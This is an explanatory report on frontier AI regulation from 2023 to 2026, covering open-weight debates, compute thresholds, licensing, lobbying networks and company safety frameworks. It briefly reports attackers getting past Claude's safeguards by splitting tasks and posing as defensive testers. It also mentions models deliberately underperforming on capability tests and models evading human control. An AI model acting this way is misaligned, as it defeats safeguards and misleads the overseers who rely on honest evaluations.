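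Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, accepted that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe, but he opposed regulating the model itself. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that a model is a mathematical function that does nothing until someone uses it, and compared it to a computer or a pen, which anyone can use to write a blackmail note. He wanted governments instead to regulate high-risk uses and hold those responsible liable, to require disclosure from anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure, and to secure dangerous equipment such as DNA printers. Willison (2023) quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who similarly thought that limiting a model's size or compute made no more sense than limiting the size of databases.

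Howard's proposals would work best on users who obey the law. Anderljung and colleagues had pointed out that criminals and hostile governments would not obey it, and that before any release, thieves could steal a model or its developer could use it internally. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Claude's safeguards failed, much as the white paper had predicted, because the attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretended to be doing defensive security testing. Anthropic was able to detect the campaign and ban the accounts because Claude ran on its own servers.

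It would not have had that option with published weights. This was part of the third premise, that models spread quickly. The most advanced models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to build but far less to run. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within a week users had posted them online. A Stanford team then used answers from an OpenAI model to fine-tune LLaMA into an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. Later research found that such imitations fell short of the original. Anderljung and colleagues thought open release was in general an important public good, but that developers should hold back the weights of potentially dangerous models until they could release them safely.

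Howard feared the effect on open models. Anyone with a model's weights can study and fine-tune it, so a company that has them is far more powerful than customers who can use only a restricted chatbot. He argued that if AI became as powerful as its developers expected, restricting access would make a few groups more powerful than any state, whereas open release would let far more people work on defences. He also doubted that governments could enforce restrictions, because people could pool their gaming computers to train a model, and preventing that would require surveillance of personal machines.

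Later events have supported parts of both sides' arguments. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, which matched OpenAI's o1 on DeepSeek's own tests about four months after o1 first appeared. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues had estimated the usual delay at one to two years. An American licence would not have bound DeepSeek, which supports Howard's doubts about enforcement. But the leading open models of 2025 came from well-funded companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, not from volunteers with gaming computers. Howard's warning about unequal access looks stronger since the June 2026 export directive cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models, although the directive was not part of a licensing system.

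### Standards, reporting and licences

The white paper proposed three building blocks for regulation. Experts from industry, universities and civil society would write safety standards, which could later become law. Regulators would get information through registration, mandatory reports, audits and whistleblower protections. Compliance could start with voluntary certification, but the paper said governments would probably also need an authority that could impose fines, and perhaps a licensing system.

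Under the proposed standards, a developer would test a model for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably people could control it, and would bring in outside experts. What it could then do would depend on the result:

- No severe risk: release without further restrictions under the frontier rules.
- No severe risk found, but considerable uncertainty: closer monitoring for perhaps a year, and limits on who could receive the weights.
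- Severe risk from some uses: release with safeguards such as identity checks on customers and restrictions on fine-tuning.
- Severe risk that the developer could not reduce with enough confidence: no release, protection against theft and possibly deletion.

After release, the developer would repeat a lighter version of the assessment, for example every three months.

A licence to release a model would work much like the approval of a new drug. The authors also discussed licences for development, which they compared to the special certificate an experimental aircraft needs before it can be tested. They wrote that either kind of licence could be excessive for models as weak as those of 2023, and would be justified only where there was evidence of large-scale risk and other methods seemed inadequate. Howard's essay barely mentions these conditions.

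Critics said licensing would favor the companies already in the lead. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, said in October 2023 that large technology companies were encouraging fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, argued in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system. The white paper listed the same danger among its uncertainties and suggested subsidies for smaller developers.

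Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, responded to criticism like Raji's by saying that rules for frontier models would burden companies with vast resources and spare start-ups that built less dangerous systems. That was true of start-ups that stayed below the threshold, but one that wanted to compete at the frontier would still need a licence and would have less money than OpenAI for lawyers and safety tests.

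The United States has not tested either prediction because it has not adopted such a system. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the June 2026 order as stopping short of formal licensing. California's 2025 law is closer to Levine's account, since its heaviest duties apply only to large developers. Not all the leading companies have behaved as Ng's theory suggests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners". In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a new political fund, with more than $100 million, that campaigns against strict state rules.

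Other critics thought the debate focused on the wrong harms. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and their co-authors answered the pause letter in a statement published three days later by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They objected that the signatories worried about imaginary "digital minds" and ignored exploited workers, the mass theft of data and the spread of synthetic media. They wanted companies to document their training data and models and to be accountable for their products' outputs. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had helped write the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress might focus on technology only once and could spend that time on concerns about extinction.

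Anderljung and colleagues had also called for urgent action on current harms, and presented frontier rules as an addition. Since then, frontier rules have not obviously crowded out rules on those harms. In April 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Governor Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots two weeks after he signed SB 53. California and the EU also require developers to publish summaries of their training data, as DAIR had asked. But nobody can know what legislators would have done with the time they spent on frontier models, and the working conditions DAIR described have received much less attention. Some consumer advocates still reject the broad category. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) wants each law to specify the kind of system and the harm, because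 a chatbot for children and a pricing algorithm need different rules.

### Who carried the idea into government

The white paper came from a small professional network that included the companies it proposed to regulate. Eight of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research arm, and a ninth had worked on it as a contractor for OpenAI. Four belonged to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Allan Dafoe had founded at Oxford, and another worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The authors thanked Jeremy Howard and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants. They noted that not every author endorsed every claim.

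The British government appointed academics directly to the AI taskforce it set up in 2023. That September, the taskforce recruited Yarin Gal of Oxford and David Krueger of Cambridge and changed its name from the Foundation Model Taskforce to the Frontier AI Taskforce.

Politico's October 2023 article examined the American side. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon paid the salaries of more than a dozen people working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes Horizon's purpose as helping policymakers keep up with new technology. Three senators chosen by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer to lead on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow, as did Senator Richard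 Blumenthal, who was preparing a licensing plan with Senator Josh Hawley. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy also gave RAND more than $15 million in April and May 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. In April, a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people at a network of policy groups and told them he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and explained that the document was not yet final.

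The article documents who paid whom and who worked where, and shows that at least one person in the network promoted licensing to Congress. Any claim that the money changed what senators did is an inference. Blumenthal's office would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan, but insisted that the senator made his own decisions. Todd Young's office said his fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. Horizon denied that it screened applicants for their views on long-term risk. Politico found, however, that Open Philanthropy had said in a 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. RAND and Open Philanthropy denied that funding or financial interests had shaped the policy advice.

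Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on its board. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that the fellows' backing should be fully disclosed. Fortune (2023), summarizing the story, described the network as "covertly wielding influence". That overstates the secrecy, since Horizon listed the placements on its own website.

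Open Philanthropy was one of several outside funders. In December, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Google, Microsoft and other companies were helping to pay congressional AI staff through a science nonprofit. Still, the economist Robin Hanson, quoted in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, called the money for AI policy staff "overwhelmingly lopsided" in favour of those worried about catastrophe.

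The wording of Biden's order is better evidence of influence. Three of the white paper's four examples of dangerous capabilities reappear in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model: weapons made by non-experts, powerful cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. The wording of the last is nearly identical, since Anderljung and colleagues wrote "deception and obfuscation" and the order has "deception or obfuscation". The drafters had probably read the paper or worked with people who used its language, though it is unclear from the text whether a company, a university researcher or a funded fellow brought it to them. The drafters left out the fourth example, disinformation, and required developers to report on their models but not to apply for a licence.

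## Training compute as the legal test for a frontier model

Biden's order required developers to report on powerful models while they were still planning or training them, before anyone could know what those models would be able to do. The order therefore applied the requirement to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, until the Commerce Department set a better test. The EU, California, New York and South Korea have since put their own compute thresholds into law.

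A developer can calculate training compute in advance, and has good reason to because it needs to budget for chips. Regulating by capability would be more direct, but Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, pointed out that people often discover what a model can do only after training, when someone may already have stolen it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that a cloud provider can check the compute figure without seeing the model's design or data. They also consider a compute threshold hard to cheat, because a company could build a model to do badly on a particular test, but would get a worse model if it cut compute and changed nothing else.

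A compute threshold also leaves out nearly everyone, because crossing one is expensive. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark of Anthropic (2024) estimated that a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $10 million and one of 10^26 about $104 million, with an allowance for bugs and failed starts.

Compute is also a rough guide to capability, because average error falls steadily as training compute grows, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Particular skills can still appear abruptly. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, early versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, and the ability seemed to emerge suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 training operations.

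### Calculating a model's compute

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters, which are mostly the model's weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. When the model predicts a token, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

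Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3, which came out that December, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts, because the model sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

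6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is less than a tenth of Llama's total, yet V3 beat Llama on most of DeepSeek's own tests.

A regulator who put all 671 billion parameters into the formula would get 6 × 10^25, eighteen times as much. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's nonprofit arm, complained that the laws gave no clear instructions for such models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) recommended counting the compute used to train every expert. The lower figure already includes all of that compute, because different tokens train different experts and a parameter not used for a token performs no operations on it.

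A model that uses all of its one trillion parameters for every token and trains on 17 trillion tokens would need 1.02 × 10^26 operations by the formula, just above 10^26.

The formula covers only pretraining, and the laws differ on what else to count. The EU AI Act's recitals include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California's law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler would leave all of this out because fine-tuning was a tiny share of the total in 2024. A model near a threshold could therefore be above it in one jurisdiction and below it in another.

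### The thresholds

| Law | Date | Threshold | Legal effect | Added test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023, revoked January 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government | None |
| EU AI Act | Adopted 2024, model rules apply from August 2025 | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties | Provider can contest it; Commission can designate smaller models |
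| European Commission guidelines | July 2025 | 10^23 | Model generally counts as general-purpose | Must generate text, audio, images or video |
| The same guidelines, on modified models | July 2025 | One-third of the original model's compute | Whoever modifies the model takes on a provider's duties | None |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025, in force January 2026 | 10^26 | Transparency duties | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties |
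| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, in force January 2027 | 10^26 | Safety and transparency duties | Revenue above $500 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved 2026 | Similar in structure to California's law | Safety framework and outside evaluation | Similar in structure to California's law |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | In force January 2026 | 10^26 | Risk-management duties | Advanced technology and a serious risk to life, safety or basic rights |

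Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and below all the 10^26 thresholds. Because Meta released it before August 2025, the EU gives Meta until August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek-V3 is above only the 10^23 figure in the European Commission's guidelines, so it has the ordinary duties of a general-purpose model unless the Commission designates it as posing a systemic risk. The imaginary model is above every general threshold in the table. Its developer would still escape California's heaviest duties if the developer's revenue were below $500 million, and South Korea would apply its further tests to the model.

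The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports the one-third rule for modified models. Under this rule, someone who fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 would become a provider only if they used more than 1.1 × 10^24 operations. Few will use that much, because fine-tuning usually takes little compute.

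### Where the numbers came from

In July 2023, a white paper by Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations as an example of a simple test for models that might be dangerous. Biden's order used the same number three months later. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, some proposals of the period would have covered models already in use, while others set the threshold above them, at 10^26 or 10^27. The order took the second approach. Its threshold was about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, and no known model had reached it.

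Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, defended the figure on those grounds. He told the Associated Press that it excluded models that tests had already shown could not cause critical harm (KSL, *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, 2024). Both he and the order's drafters treated the number as temporary. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls the order's threshold a "plausible first draft" whose basic purpose was to get four companies talking to the federal government about their safety plans. A rough number was good enough for that purpose, but it is a weaker basis for the state laws that later adopted it.

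In Europe, the 10^25 figure was in a compromise text by 7 December 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). Two days later the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) objected that it was too high, as he knew of only GPT-4 and perhaps two or three other models above it. In March 2024 Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. He was right about the direction, since by June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25.

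Hooker found no explanation in any of the policies for choosing one power of ten over another. The Commission gave more support for its 10^23 figure. Its guidelines cite eight small models that took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. These examples help show how much training compute a model needs for general-purpose ability, but not the level at which it becomes dangerous.

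The American compute threshold for biology models looks the least well founded. By 2024 the protein model xTrimoPGLM had used six times the threshold, and Hooker saw no clear sign that it was riskier than earlier models. The rule was also easy to avoid because it covered only models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. A developer could keep such data below half of the total and face the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher.

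### The objections

Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk changes too fast for any fixed compute threshold to remain useful. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

Comparing models by parameter count overstates the difference in training compute a little, because small models often train on more text. Llama 3 8B has about a twentieth of Falcon 180B's parameters, but it trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so by the 6ND formula it used about a fifth of the compute. That is still a big difference between two models released less than a year apart.

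Better methods explain much of the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research which found that improved algorithms have the same effect as doubling the available compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023, when Biden's order set that number as its threshold, would have taken about 1.3 × 10^25 in January 2026, when California's law came into force with the same threshold.

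A more deliberate way to save compute is distillation, in which a small "student" model trains on a larger model's answers, as the Stanford imitation of ChatGPT did. The student may be nearly as capable as the larger model while staying below 10^25, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. Fenwick doubts that distillation would let developers avoid the EU's rules, because the AI Act also allows classification by benchmarks and other indicators. California's law has no such alternative, but the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

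The training count also leaves out the compute a model uses at inference, such as when it produces many answers and keeps the best. Hooker cited an estimate that techniques applied after training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. With a tenfold gain, a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations would perform like one trained with 8 × 10^25 but still fall below the EU's threshold. Her essay came out in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, a model designed to use more compute at inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats her objections about inference and distillation, but neither the EU nor California has changed its threshold in response.

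### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept much of this criticism. Compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". They reply to Hooker that a threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. They argue that the developer of such a model should notify the government and test the model, and that the results should determine which safeguards it needs. EU law already treats online platforms this way. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess their risks, even though the number of users does not measure harm.

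Using a compute threshold to trigger scrutiny works well for a harmless model that exceeds it. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked on a podcast what would happen if a model needed 10^26 operations to cure cancer. Under Biden's order, its developer would have had to report on it, share its test results and describe its security, and could then have released it. In the EU, a provider can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the amount of compute used to train it.

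The reply is less convincing for a dangerous model below the threshold, because the law never requires the closer look. Heim and Koessler expected compute to become a less useful guide only gradually. They thought improvements after pretraining were unlikely to let a model match one with orders of magnitude more compute. DeepSeek's R1 is a possible counterexample. DeepSeek made it by applying more reinforcement learning to V3's base model, which had used about a third of the compute set as the EU's threshold, and R1 performed nearly as well as o1. But OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, so outsiders cannot tell how large the difference in compute was.

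Thresholds can still provide an early warning. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first. A government that examines the largest models can learn what cheaper ones may soon be able to do. This works only if the threshold is low enough to cover the leading models. The American threshold was too high at first, since no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 by July 2024.

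Regulators could change the compute threshold, but it is unclear whether they should raise or lower it. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous capability, which is a reason to lower it. But they also let start-ups and universities do more with the same budget, so unless the threshold rises, these smaller developers may come under rules meant for the largest companies. Hooker proposes replacing the fixed threshold with a percentile of each year's models and combining it with other measures of risk. A percentile would adjust automatically, but it would select a similar share of models every year whether or not they had become more dangerous.

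### Other tests, and how they would treat DeepSeek

Several American bills combine the compute test with one based on money. The second test protects small companies but cannot bring in a model that falls below the compute threshold. SB 1047's minimum training cost of $100 million was almost exactly Clark's estimate of the cost of 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler note that the computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so within a few years many models above 10^26 would have cost too little to be covered. California's later law uses the developer's revenue, which does not fall with the price of chips.

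Even without the compute test, DeepSeek would fall below the $500 million revenue threshold. In March 2025 it calculated that its services could theoretically earn about $562,000 a day, or $205 million a year, which is less than half the threshold, and said its actual revenue was much lower.

In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies instead of models. Its $1 billion spending test would cover small models from large developers, such as o1-mini, but it probably would not have covered DeepSeek. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on chips in total, which suggests a large company but not necessarily one that spends $1 billion a year on research. An American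 regulator would also have trouble checking the accounts of a private Chinese firm.

The US order of June 2026 defines frontier models by their advanced cyber capabilities, not by training compute or company size. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, it gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking these capabilities and decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer a model for assessment and give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners.

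This is the only one of the three alternatives that could cover a cheap model from a small company, but V3 probably would not have qualified. In September 2025 CAISI tested several DeepSeek models, including a later version of V3, and found that they trailed the best American models at cyber tasks. The order's test covers only cyber capabilities, so it might not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

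Heim and Koessler describe several weaknesses of capability tests. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but find it very hard to prove that it lacks one. A developer may choose favourable tests, and a model may underperform on purpose. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder to game, but also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the threshold is sensible. No one can test a model before it exists, so Heim and Koessler would use capability tests on models that have crossed a compute threshold, not as a replacement for the threshold.

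The order also depends on the developer's cooperation, and DeepSeek has little reason to show an unreleased model to the US government. CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without permission in 2025 because the company had published the weights. Tests done after publication can still inform the government's defences, but they come too late to delay the release.

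## Company promises and safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

The US government was relying on developers' cooperation three years before the order of June 2026. On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to announce eight voluntary commitments. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and Biden did not issue his own executive order until three months later.

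### The White House commitments

The White House fact sheet, archived as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight promises. The companies would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and share information about risks with governments and one another. They would protect unreleased weights from theft and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. The other four promises were about public trust: developing ways to mark AI-generated content, reporting publicly on what each system could and could not do, researching social risks, and working on problems such as cancer and climate change.

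The July promises covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then released (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). A company behind the frontier could have signed without ever building a model they covered. In September eight more companies signed (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Apple joined in July 2024.

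The White House presented the commitments as a temporary "bridge to government action" (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and the companies agreed to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 but left the commitments in place.

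Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum gives its members a way to share information about risks and publishes non-binding technical reports on safety practices.

### How a safety framework works

The White House commitments called for tests but didn't specify what a company should do if a test revealed a danger. In 2023, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed that companies decide in advance which results would oblige them to add safeguards or stop. Anthropic published the first such policy, or safety framework, that September.

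The developer starts by describing how its model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by coaching a novice through making a pathogen. It then sets a threshold, the level of ability at which the danger becomes serious. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the companies' wording. Anthropic's threshold was a model that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such a weapon. OpenAI's was a model that gave a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed year matters because, if OpenAI compared each model with the previous year's chatbots, every new one might add only a little help, even if ten years of chatbots together added a great deal.

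The next step is to test the model. The cheaper tests are quizzes on laboratory methods. An uplift trial costs more, and compares how well one group of novices does a task with the model and another group does it without. Testers also have to try hard to draw out what the model can do, because a determined criminal would.

If the model reaches the threshold, the developer applies two kinds of safeguards. The first kind makes misuse harder. For example, smaller AI models called classifiers scan questions and answers and block the dangerous ones. The second kind protects the model's weights from thieves, who could run a stolen model without restrictions. A developer that cannot get these safeguards ready in time must withhold the model or, in more serious cases, stop developing it.

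The three best-known frameworks followed this outline but differed in how firmly they required a stop.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Main dangers | Catastrophic misuse, such as weapons development; models that act and copy themselves without human control | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; autonomy; automated AI research |
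| Levels | AI Safety Levels, the later ones undefined | Low, medium, high or critical in each category | Critical Capability Levels |
| If safeguards fall short | Pause training or release | No release at "high", no further development at "critical" | Put development or release on hold, or add other protocols |

Google DeepMind's pledge was the loosest, since the company could add a protocol and continue. Anthropic's pledge sounded the firmest, although it covered levels the company had not yet defined.

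All three companies kept control of what their frameworks said. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories of danger in its second version, from April 2025, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list that September. Either decision may have been sensible, but nobody outside the companies had a vote on it.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen organisations promised to publish frameworks of their own. The American signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and Zhipu of China. No Chinese company had signed the White House commitments.

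The frameworks were due by the next summit, in France in February 2025. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories also agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and to explain how they had chosen them. If no safeguard could keep a model's risks below those thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it. Within eight months, Anthropic's pause pledge had become an industry standard on paper. But each company still set its own thresholds, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate".

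More companies joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and METR puts the total at twenty. The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check, but the commitments set no penalty for breaking it. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve published frameworks. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories with none: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones.

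### How legislators used the frameworks

A 2023 note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, predicted that the commitments might shape later rules. The companies' safety frameworks shaped those rules more directly than the White House commitments did. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and to describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. Signatories of the EU's code of practice must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

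Anthropic (2026) writes that the principles behind such policies informed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code. The claim is self-interested but plausible, because legislators who copy an existing practice don't have to prove that it is feasible, and companies that already follow it have less reason to object.

However, the developer still writes the content, and the risk of a fine may encourage its lawyers to promise as little as possible. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, add that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Most of the frameworks they read use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which would make it hard for a court to find a breach.

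### Evidence on compliance

Wang and colleagues assessed whether companies had kept the White House commitments. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and applied them to all sixteen signatories. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

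The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, and Apple scored lowest with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Membership may explain little of that gap, since the Forum's members are also the companies with the most to report about frontier models.

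Scores for individual promises varied even more. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps promote them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Eleven of the sixteen companies published nothing that met any part of the promise to protect model weights. The average score for that promise is 17 percent in the paper's abstract and 23 percent in its results section, and the company scores fit the lower figure. Marking AI-generated content had the highest average, 92 percent, partly because companies without audio or image models passed automatically.

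These scores measure disclosure. A company that guarded its weights well but did not say so would get zero for that commitment, although only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Its criticism of the government is stronger. The White House set up no way to monitor the promises, so two years later the public could not tell whether companies had kept them.

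A company's failure to act was easier to see when another party was waiting for it. In November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's testing institute this access.

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, and zero on promising that outside evaluators could publish their findings without interference.

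The scores were low partly because the study compared the companies with industries that have decades of practice. It also graded what companies wrote, not what they did. But a company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written on each point would have scored 54 percent, so most of them could have promised much more by using provisions that others had already written.

Anthropic has voluntarily reported some small lapses of its own. A review in October 2024 found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic techniques out of some of them (Anthropic, 2026). But the company responded to the late tests partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025 it also narrowed its next security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that standard.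 *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticizes developers across the industry for defining what safety means, judging whether they have achieved it and interpreting the results themselves.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Self-regulation was more likely to work at Anthropic than anywhere else. The company had published the first safety framework and the highest-scoring one, and it had promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Its original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, stated that the safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in that case. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy without the pledge.

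Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still provides for a delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have its own. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. Otherwise the company can go ahead, but it must publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and keeps its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons.

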